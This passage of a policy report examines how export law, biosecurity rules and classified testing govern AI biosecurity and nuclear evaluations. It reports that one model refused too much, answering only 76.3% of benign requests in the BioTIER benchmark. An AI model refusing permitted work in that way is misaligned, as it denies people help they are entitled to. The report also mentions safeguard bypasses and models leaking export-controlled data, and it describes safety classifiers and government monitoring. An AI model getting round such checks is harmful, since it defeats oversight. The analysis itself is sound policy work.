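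The conventions matter more once a test moves into a laboratory. If evaluators made a toxic agent to see whether a model's instructions worked, they would have to justify both the agent and the quantity, however good their intentions. They would also need records that showed their purpose to a skeptic. Governments would need such records most, because another country could easily mistake a secret program that designs and makes new agents, even a defensive one, for a weapons program.

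### A released model as an exporter

Export law can also give developers a reason to test. If showing a controlled answer to one foreign colleague is an export, a developer whose public chatbot gives the same answer to users around the world may be exporting on a much larger scale.

Just Security argues that the company that built and runs the model is the best candidate to be held responsible for those exports, and that the foreign user cannot be, because the user is the recipient. The company decides who gets access and which safeguards to install. Civil penalties for export violations do not depend on intent, so a company could be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering.

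The Law Reform Institute, where two of Bloomfield's co-authors work, tested whether this could happen in practice. With help from an ITAR expert, it asked public models from four leading US developers plain questions, without trying to bypass their safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of military item. The institute did not publish the categories, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. The test also did not measure how often models give such answers or how useful the answers are.

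Bloomfield and colleagues accept that this liability could make companies more careful about evaluating their models. A developer that finds controlled answers before release can train the model not to give them or add a filter, while a developer that chooses not to test has no defense against a civil penalty. But testing also creates a record of what the company knew, which could count against it if it released the model anyway.

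The incentive depends on the threat of enforcement, which a company could reasonably doubt. Just Security describes full compliance as practically impossible. A chatbot cannot reliably tell who its users are or where they live, and it cannot do hours of legal analysis before each reply. Blocking every topic on the control lists would severely limit its usefulness to engineers and students. If every developer is probably in breach to some degree, a company may see little benefit in slightly reducing its own violations. Just Security therefore proposes that the agencies set the strictest expectations for the most sensitive technologies and allow more flexibility elsewhere. That would make the incentive more credible where biological testing matters most.

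### Requests for an exception

In an October 2025 letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, OpenAI called for BIS and DDTC to issue general authorizations or confirm that companies do not need them (Lehane, 2025). The authorizations would cover exports and deemed exports connected with AI safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and in "other sensitive domains". Either option would let companies work with "vetted personnel" without applying for individual licenses.

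The request is one bullet point in an eleven-page letter mostly about electricity and industry. Lehane does not say who would vet the personnel, what records companies would keep or whether specialists from every country would qualify. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in faster testing, although that does not make the request wrong.

Bloomfield and colleagues developed a more detailed plan. They first want both agencies to state in published guidance that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve US national security, and to explain which kinds of license fit them. The agencies would promise to answer applications within a fixed time. BIS would also state that such evaluations do not need a license under the ban on assisting weapons work.

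Their second proposal is a narrow safe harbor, made up of an exception in the EAR and a matching exemption in the ITAR. Approved organizations could then share test material with foreign specialists without applying for a license each time. Possible conditions include limiting the exception to people from low-risk countries, screening staff, keeping records for the government to inspect, and undergoing periodic audits. They also propose similar treatment for chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, which developers usually run at the same time.

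The guidance would have little downside for the public, and the statement on assisting weapons work would remove a doubt that protects nobody. The exception is a harder choice because a licensing officer can refuse a transfer before it happens, while an auditor can only discover a bad one after the reader has learned what the transcript contains. Under the EAR the difference would be modest, since many transfers to Australia Group nationals already need no license. The ITAR exemption would make a bigger difference and would cover more dangerous information.

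Guaranteed response times for ITAR applications might be a better place to start. They would keep advance review while addressing developers' most direct complaint, that approval takes too long for their schedules. If the agencies then found that they were approving nearly every application from vetted evaluators, a wider exemption would be easier to defend.

### What the agencies have done since

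On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order concerned cybersecurity, not biological testing. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, a US company had told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards.

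Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the order also covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer. On June 26, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

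The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access. The firm says that requiring a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, is unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. BIS undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

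The main lesson for evaluators is that they may need a license just to log in to a model. The theory behind the June order required one, whereas under the usual reading the Canadian specialist could log in freely and the law restricted only the model's answers. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use Mythos 5 without a license, so any safety work they did on it would have had to stop or pass to colleagues. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch, and the same order would have barred the institute's foreign staff from continuing.

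The episode may also make developers more nervous about what testers find. A reported weakness in a model's safeguards led to the model's withdrawal worldwide, though Anthropic maintained that the weakness was narrow and that other public models had the same abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argued that the government has the means to evaluate models but no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. Without one, a company that invites outside testers cannot predict what restrictions a bad result will bring. The government's best defense is that it may have to act before it is certain, because nobody can take back a capability that has already spread.

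In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on AI exports, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It restricts advanced chips and overseas data centers that supply computing power to companies from certain countries, and withdraws an earlier rule that would have covered model weights. The bureau's summary of the changes includes no exception or guidance for safety testing. Legal commentary on the June order focuses on the Commerce Department and reports no matching step from the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), whose rules leave evaluators with fewer options.

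There is still little evidence that export law has held back biological testing. Lehane calls the approval process lengthy, and Bloomfield and colleagues take OpenAI's complaint as a sign that the difficulty is real. But neither names an evaluation that a company delayed or narrowed while waiting for a license, or a case in which an agency penalized someone for a good-faith test. They argue mainly from the text of the rules and the pressure on developers to release models quickly.

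That pressure makes the argument plausible, and some of the harm would be hard to see from outside. A company that leaves a foreign expert off its team files no license application, so the decision would not appear in licensing records. Developers could supply better evidence by reporting how often they exclude specialists or drop questions because of export controls, and the agencies could publish how long they take to decide on applications for safety testing.

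## Biosecurity oversight of laboratory studies and sensitive data

Export law applies to information wherever people share it, but most biosecurity rules apply to organisms, laboratories and research grants. The developer in the hypothetical evaluation could finish its written test without any biosafety official hearing about it. If the company then checked a worrying result with a laboratory trial, other rules could apply, depending on the organism, the funder and whether volunteers took part.

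### Permission to hold a dangerous organism

The strictest US rules cover "select agents", a list of pathogens and toxins that could severely harm people, animals or plants. The list includes Ebola virus, ricin and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a select agent must first register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run jointly. Private companies must register too. Of the 230 organizations registered at the end of 2024, 17% were commercial, according to the program's annual report.

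An applicant lists the agents it wants, the work it plans, the rooms it will use and everyone who will have access. Each person must pass an FBI records check, which is valid for three years. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of the program as a possible model for AI regulation, explains that a laboratory needs a security plan against theft, a biosafety plan to protect its staff from infection, and a plan for responding to incidents. Inspectors return when a registration is due for renewal and after serious breaches, and sometimes arrive unannounced. Certain experiments, such as those that make an agent resistant to drugs, need separate approval.

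In 2024 the program carried out 196 inspections and barred 18 people from access. Laboratories reported 273 releases, a term that includes worker exposures inside the building, and none caused illness. These are the program's own figures, and they can't show what would have happened without it. Anderson-Samways and Acharya offer some independent evidence that registration has an effect. By 2016 the program, which then oversaw about 300 organizations, had suspended or revoked about ten registrations.

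Registration can be slow. Of the seven new applications the program approved in 2024, four dated from 2023 and one from 2019. An AI developer could not count on registering in the weeks before a release, but it should rarely need to, because the hands-on uplift trials published so far used harmless organisms that are not on the list.

The list is also the program's main weakness. Anderson-Samways and Acharya argue that it covers pathogens already known to be dangerous but misses new, potentially worse ones that somebody might engineer. They prefer Canada's system, which has a list but also requires a license for potentially dangerous work on organisms not on the list.

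### Gain-of-function rules since May 2025

Other US rules concern what researchers do to an organism. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, sometimes to learn how a disease might evolve. Until 2025, the government oversaw the riskiest federally funded work through policies on "dual-use" research, meaning legitimate research whose results could also do harm. An executive order of May 5, 2025, suspended federal funding for work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, followed with notices on May 7 and June 18, both listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

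The United States Government replaced its 2024 dual-use policy with a new one on July 20, 2026. The new policy names seven dangerous outcomes, including making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment or escape detection, and recreating an extinct agent. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it could seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes. Federal agencies may no longer fund any such research.

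Work that merely could lead to such an outcome remains eligible after review. The lead researcher and a committee of at least five specialists at the institution must weigh the risks and benefits, and a single national board then advises the funding agency, ideally within 90 days. The researcher's safety plan must change the experiment to prevent the dangerous outcome, not just promise to contain the result. If the work unexpectedly seems to go beyond what the rules allow, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and its eligibility for more for up to five years.

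The policy judges projects by their risk rather than by a fixed list, which partly answers the objection to the Select Agent Program but makes it harder to tell which projects it covers. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long favored stricter regulation, said the policy could turn out both too lax and too strict. It also reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would weaken the US response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

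The changeover is still under way. Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension lasts until the guidance and the review system are both in place.

The most important point for AI evaluators is that the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the design in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House chose to set up an interagency group to watch developments in AI and biology instead of banning funding for such work.

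An institution that accepts federal money for life-sciences research must check all its work in the field against the definitions, including privately funded projects. Los Alamos, a federal laboratory, would therefore have to check any repeat of its pilot study with common bacteria, though the study should pass easily. A private organization with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same check, but skipping it might count against a later application for funds.

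### Review inside the institution

Institutional biosafety committees review experiments involving genetic engineering under NIH guidelines that are nearly 50 years old. The guidelines bind institutions that receive NIH support for such research, and others can follow them voluntarily. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards, strengthen the committees and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. The comment period ended in October.

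An uplift study also involves human participants, so it goes before an institutional review board, the committee that protects them. The board considers whether volunteers have given informed consent and whether the study exposes them to unreasonable risk. Under federal human-subjects regulations, boards should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board could reasonably conclude that it must protect volunteers from hazards such as chemical splashes but need not consider what they might do with their new skills. The biosafety committee, meanwhile, looks mainly at the organism and the laboratory.

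British and European rules depend less on who funds the work than US rules do. In Britain, anyone who keeps a pathogen or toxin listed in statute must notify the Home Office, and police can inspect the security arrangements. Separate regulations require anyone doing genetic modification to assess the risks and to notify the Health and Safety Executive before first using a site for it. EU directives impose similar duties, which member states enforce through their own laws. A private company in London or Berlin that ran a trial with a harmless engineered virus would therefore have obligations that a privately funded US company might not.

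| Oversight | What triggers it | Written test of a model | Hands-on trial with a harmless engineered organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Select Agent Program | Holding a listed pathogen or toxin | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| US gain-of-function policy | Federal life-sciences funding | Allows computational work, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern | Funded institutions must check the trial against the definitions |
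| US biosafety committee | NIH support for genetic engineering at the institution | Does not apply | Applies at those institutions; optional elsewhere |
| US institutional review board | Federally funded research on people, or the institution's own rules | Applies only if people take part as research subjects | Applies on the same conditions |
| British and EU rules on genetic modification | Work with genetically modified microorganisms | Do not apply | Apply whoever pays |

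### Whether written tests need biosecurity review

No row of the table covers the developer's written test, even if its helpful-only model produces material that a biosecurity expert would want kept secure. Export controls limit which foreign nationals may read the transcripts, but no biosecurity rule governs how the company stores them.

There is a good argument that oversight starting in the laboratory leaves a gap. The uplift studies suggest that AI helps people more with computer-based work than with laboratory work, so this oversight begins after the stage at which models help most. In one benchmark that Chan and colleagues describe, every AI agent outperformed the median human expert on tasks that included evading the screening of DNA orders. The 2026 policy counts an information hazard among the harms that can make research dangerous, but only when the research involves a biological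 agent.

The same evidence can be used to argue the opposite. If physical work is still the harder part, rules about it protect the public at the stage where an attacker is most likely to fail. Transcripts pose no risk of accidental infection, and biosafety committees have no special skill in securing computer files. A 90-day wait for review could also last longer than the whole period between finishing a model and releasing it. Because no biosecurity board has to approve the release, a rule that covered only testing would make it harder to test whether a model is dangerous than to release it.

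That last point seems decisive against extending laboratory rules to written tests, but it does not justify letting each company decide how to handle its most sensitive transcripts. A narrower duty to store those transcripts securely and record who opens them would address the risk without requiring anyone to get permission to ask a question.

The more serious US gap is in the oversight of laboratory work. The Select Agent Program applies to private companies, but only for listed agents. The gain-of-function policy covers unlisted agents, but it binds only institutions with federal funding. A privately funded company that modifies an unlisted organism to test whether a model's advice works may therefore be subject to neither. Stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require new legislation, according to the policy itself.

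### Grading information by risk

If organisms are a poor guide to which information needs protection, regulators could grade the information itself. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five "Biosecurity Data Levels", modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. The level for each type of pathogen data would depend on how much training on it could add to a model's dangerous abilities, and restrictions would match the level. Most biological data would stay open.

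An experiment with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, helps explain the focus on data. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers then trained the model further on 110 such viruses and restored a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Filtering one model's training data therefore does little if anyone can download the missing data and add it. Restricting the data could make that harder, although much of it is already public and nobody can recall the copies. Restrictions could also do harm in an outbreak, when scientists most need to share new sequences quickly, so the scheme would need a fast exception for emergencies.

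*BioTIER*, which the biosecurity organization SecureBio released in July 2026, grades what people ask of a chatbot. Its 542 requests fall into three sets:

- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 requests for the small body of knowledge most relevant to mass harm, such as ways around DNA screening. SecureBio recommends that developers exclude this material from training data and that models withhold it from general users. Only specially vetted biosecurity experts would have access, to test what a model can still do.
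- Biomedical DURC, short for "dual-use research of concern", has 149 requests about methods that are useful to science but open to misuse, such as general virus engineering. Verified researchers could get answers, while the public could not.
- Related Biology has 144 requests that any user should be able to make. Some deliberately come close to a dangerous subject, to check whether models refuse too much.

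Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the requests by hand. Each request went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. The team then used language models to look for missing topics and wrote more requests to cover them.

SecureBio sent each request ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. On the two restricted sets combined, correct refusals ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 was also the most overcautious, answering only 76.3% of the requests it should have answered, while most models answered more than 98%. Its mistakes clustered near the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, where experts might also disagree. Nearly every model handled one topic in the most dangerous set poorly, and SecureBio withheld the topic's name.

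The results also changed quickly. When the team retested four models in July, a few weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the restricted requests had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. A developer or regulator still relying on the first scores would have been wrong about both models.

The figures come from plain, single requests by an ordinary user, and SecureBio did not check whether the answers were accurate. It counted refusing a Biomedical DURC request as correct because the user was unverified, so the results do not show whether graded access would work for the scientists it is meant to help.

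Differences between models are a bigger problem for graded access. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 restricted requests, so a person refused by one model could try another. Graded access would help much more if the leading developers adopted the same grades, but it still wouldn't cover openly downloadable models. The downloadable model that refused the most restricted requests in the test refused less than half of them.

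The grades could be useful to evaluators sooner. A team could assign one of the three grades to each question and transcript, and reserve its strictest storage and access limits for the top grade. Reviewers could then check whether the team followed these rules, which are more precise than a promise to handle sensitive material carefully.

Someone would still have to verify the researchers. The Select Agent Program has 8,902 people with current FBI clearance, which shows that checks on this scale are feasible. But it clears people for work at registered laboratories, so an evaluator at an AI company that holds no pathogens would have no obvious way to apply. The check also screens for legal grounds to exclude someone and does not establish that the person needs a dangerous answer or can judge it.

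### The Johns Hopkins letter

In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from export licensing. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote to the same office that month, but its *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025) argued that missing rules were holding companies back.

Their first example was the federal framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which would have required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen. The May 2025 executive order called for a revised version within 90 days, but none had appeared when they wrote. More than 30 leading suppliers had promised to screen voluntarily, which the center believed put careful companies at a disadvantage against careless ones. The missing revision matters to AI evaluation because screening is one of the physical barriers that make a model's harmful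 advice less dangerous. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter in June 2026 asking lawmakers to make screening mandatory, Nextgov reported.

Hopkins and colleagues also warned in the letter that a developer could face lawsuits if someone used its model to build a biological weapon, especially if the developer had not followed the industry's best practices. The biological tests that large companies run are expensive, so smaller firms may be unable to meet that standard. CAISI evaluates models itself, but Hopkins and colleagues doubted that it could keep up with demand.

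One proposal is for CAISI to write biosecurity standards after public consultation, and for NIST to accredit outside evaluators to certify companies that meet them. A certificate would be strong evidence of reasonable care if someone later sued the company. Federal accreditation is meant to stop companies from seeking out the most lenient certifier, which was a weakness of a California bill with a similar aim, according to the proposal.

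The plan would address the bottleneck and give evaluators a recognized status that they now lack. However, it departs from the biological precedent. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that the Select Agent Program does not appear to delegate inspections to outsiders. They were unsure whether outsiders should replace federal inspectors, but thought outside advice could help. Even accredited certifiers would have a reason to be lenient if developers paid them, so NIST would need to audit their work. The letter also omits how accredited evaluators should protect the hazardous material they collect. Standards that covered this could create a duty of secure storage, which does not now apply to written tests.

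### Questions for a review board

A board that receives a proposal for an uplift study should first establish that the study needs hazardous material at all. After that, it needs to cover the ground that lies between the biosafety committee and the institutional review board. These questions would do most of that work:

- What will participants be able to do afterward that they could not do before? The board should consider the whole set of skills, since several harmless lessons may add up to a worrying one.
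- How will the researchers choose participants? An advertisement for novices who want to learn virology could attract the wrong person, but heavy screening could leave a group that tells little about the public.
- Could any step give an organism one of the seven properties in the federal policy, even by accident? The proposal should name the person who can halt the work, and the board should expect a report within 24 hours whether or not federal money is involved.
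- Which version of the model will participants use, and can they reach it outside supervised sessions? If its safeguards are off, the researchers should log every exchange and stop access when the study ends.
- Who reads the conversations while the study is running, and what will that person do if a participant starts asking about weapons? Participants should know about the monitoring before they agree to take part.
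- What result would end the study early? A trial that finds a very large benefit has answered its question, and continuing would only train more people.
- Who will hold the transcripts, for how long, and under which grade of access?
- Does anyone on the board work for the developer or depend on its money? The federal policy forbids conflicts of interest on its review committees, and a privately funded study has at least as much need of that rule.

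## Testing with classified information

The board that reviews an uplift study can usually read the whole proposal. But if the study concerned nuclear weapons design, a board without security clearances could not lawfully see the correct answers, and the evaluator who wrote the questions might not know them either. A clearance is the government's permission to see classified information, normally only what a person's work requires. Some tests need cleared people to write the questions or mark the answers, because nobody else can compare a model's answers with what the government knows.

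### Nuclear information that starts out secret

Most US secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats "restricted data", which includes certain information about nuclear weapons, as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. As Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*, it would apply even to an undergraduate who worked out such information alone.

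The best-known test of the doctrine came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how to build a hydrogen bomb. Morland had relied on interviews and publicly available information. The government argued that the danger came from presenting certain concepts together for the first time, and a federal judge temporarily blocked publication. The government later dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the question. Zhang and Henderson see a close parallel with AI, because a language model can combine public sources in the same way.

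Suppose the imaginary developer adds nuclear questions to its evaluation and hires a physicist who has no clearance. She can tell whether an answer contradicts a textbook, but not whether it matches a classified design. She may not know that the answer is secret, because a complete public list of nuclear secrets would reveal them. If she asks a government official whether the model was right, a "yes" would confirm restricted data to someone who isn't allowed to have it. The company's safest legal choice is to leave the questions out, but then nobody learns how well the model can answer them.

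The physicist is unlikely to go to prison. The act's criminal penalties apply to people who communicate or receive restricted data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. A tester who is trying to prevent harm has a good argument that neither condition applies. Zhang and Henderson are less confident about developers. They note that the judge in the 1979 case seemed to infer the publisher's "reason to believe" from the danger of the information itself, and that AI companies have publicly warned about the nuclear risks of their own models. But they cite no case of the government using the act against an AI developer or evaluator.

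The model might be restricted data too. Zhang and Henderson suggest that published weights might themselves be "born secret" if anyone could retrieve nuclear secrets from them, but that the doctrine might apply only to the outputs of a model behind working filters. By that reasoning, a helpful-only model with its classifiers off looks more like the published weights, even if it never leaves the developer's servers.

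A developer could challenge such a reading in court. Mark and Scher (2025), who consider the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that an order blocking publication would be presumptively unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That protection would help little if a company had only a few weeks to finish its tests. Zhang and Henderson instead want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy, and guidance on how to test for them.

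### How Anthropic and the NNSA divided the work

In April 2024 Anthropic began a partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear weapons stockpile. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the two sides worked together without exchanging their most sensitive information. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They could recognize a dangerous answer without Anthropic's staff needing to know the classified facts behind that judgment.

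The NNSA then drew up a list of risk indicators, which help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to use it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that flags worrying conversations as they happen.

Checking the classifier was harder, because Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect its secrets. Anthropic therefore used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic improved the classifier, and they repeated the process.

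| Material | Who held it | What the other side received |
|---|---|---|
| Classified nuclear information | NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories | Risk indicators and example prompts that Anthropic could lawfully use |
| Claude models | Anthropic | Access for NNSA red-teamers in a secure environment |
| Users' conversations | Anthropic | Artificial prompts in their place |
| Classifier | Anthropic | Its scores on the artificial prompts |

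In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the total at more than 300 prompts, so probably about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 50 would have roughly a one-in-five chance of flagging none of those 80.

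The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's real traffic, flagging some discussions of news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test, though Anthropic gives no figures for real use.

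All the published numbers are for the classifier. Anthropic's account does not include what the NNSA found in its year of red-teaming, so the public knows roughly how well the classifier works but not how much information about nuclear weapons Claude can provide. The missing findings are relevant to a criticism by Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in nuclear safety and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. According to the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, she considers the effort "security theater" because a model that never had access to nuclear secrets cannot reveal them.

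Morland's article is a partial answer, since he had no access to secrets either. So is the work of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate. In 1976 he designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the government then classified his work. The people best placed to know whether Claude can do anything similar cannot discuss the details.

Anthropic's partnership with the NNSA is still the clearest public example of how to test a model for classified dangers without spreading classified information. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could set up similar arrangements with the agency. Zhang and Henderson doubt that private conversations with officials will be enough once smaller developers have models this capable. Those developers are also the least likely to employ anyone with a security clearance.

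### Executive Order 14409

The nuclear partnership began with one company, but for hacking the White House ordered a standing process. It did so in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which also gave the NSA its larger role. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop the classified benchmark and choose the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Before deciding that a model meets the threshold, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

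The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not become a covered frontier model.

A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, government access is optional, lasts up to 30 days, and comes with terms that protect the company's confidential information and guard against leaks by insiders. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, counts the 30 days back from the public release, but under the order's wording they end when the trusted partners receive the model, which could be earlier. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. In May, the White House postponed a signing ceremony over concerns that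 the original order would make US companies less competitive.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let defenders use a powerful model before attackers can. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible recipients of access to covered models, but it sets no criteria for choosing among them. When the framework was ready in August, nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Britain's testers therefore could not tell from public information whether they would get early access this way.

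Developers may formally decline all of this. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless pointed to the "significant institutional architecture" behind the voluntary arrangement. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which gave every other developer a reason to cooperate. Forlini reports that the government then worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and that Google let officials see a cybersecurity model before its launch.

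The process may have become stricter since. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but names none of them. If the report is right, the government is using something close to the licensing power that the order disclaims, and developers have no published standard they can use to contest a refusal.

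The NSA's reach may also be wider than the term "covered frontier model" implies. In August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were participating. The design partly explains why the NSA wants broad access, since the agency cannot know whether a model crosses the threshold until somebody has tested it.

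CISA shares formal responsibility for the benchmark but is poorly placed to act as a counterweight. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted in an analysis of the order that the Trump administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

### CAISI's smaller public role

Before the order, CAISI was the main point of contact for developers that wanted government testing. The agreements it announced in May 2026 added to two earlier ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the earlier two dated from 2024 and had new terms reflecting the administration's priorities. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government teams had access to its systems at several stages of development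 and contributed national security expertise that the company valued.

As a civilian body, CAISI also used to publish some of its findings. The June order reduced its role. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA must consult Commerce, acting through the head of NIST, among other departments, but CAISI has no say of its own in which models count as covered.

Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the report, noted that the *Journal* relied on unnamed sources. In November, an Associated Press story supported the claim. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), describes CAISI as a "tiny" division that has no permanent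 leader and has stopped publishing its research.

CAISI has continued to publish some of its work. NIST's list of the center's publications includes guidance on handling incidents during testing and an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. The assessment is an example of the work on the risks of Chinese models that Senator Ted Budd stressed when he asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). But anyone can download GLM-5.3 and test it, so a public report on it is weak evidence that CAISI remains free to publish what it finds in unreleased American models.

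The center has also changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), another version of the Associated Press story, adds that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wants fast releases could use that channel to pressure testers. There is no public evidence that this has changed a result, but outsiders would find it harder to notice with fewer published results.

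### What secrecy protects

The government has publicly explained little of its case for secrecy. The White House declined to comment when Axios reported that it would show the finished framework only to participating companies. But it is easy to make a good argument for a classified benchmark. A realistic hacking test might use unpatched software flaws, or methods that US intelligence has seen foreign hackers use. Publishing the tasks would help attackers, reveal what the NSA knows about its opponents, and let developers train their models on the questions. A published threshold could also show a foreign intelligence service which models were most worth stealing.

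Nuclear history offers some support for keeping dangerous findings secret. Mark and Scher recount how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began withholding results voluntarily before the US government required it. One unpublished measurement showed that a common material would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong and turned to a scarce alternative, but never obtained enough of it.

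More recently, according to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The matter stayed secret for months, until the NSA issued a public warning in December with advice on moving to stronger encryption. The delay gave the agency time to prepare, but organizations that relied on weaker encryption did not know during those months that they should hurry to replace it.

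VandeHei also calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the leading models. That is probably an overstatement, since CAISI has done such testing too, but the NSA has far more people, and it has access to intelligence that a small civilian office would struggle to match.

The main drawback of classified testing is that outsiders cannot find the testers' mistakes, and government testers do make mistakes, as UK AISI's July 2026 test showed. Researchers could go back to the notebooks from the Active Site trial and correct the account of why novices had failed, but nobody outside government could do the same for a classified benchmark. If the NSA set its threshold too high, a dangerous model could be released without extra scrutiny, and if too low, harmless models would be delayed for no reason. Either way, the public would see only whether a model had been released.

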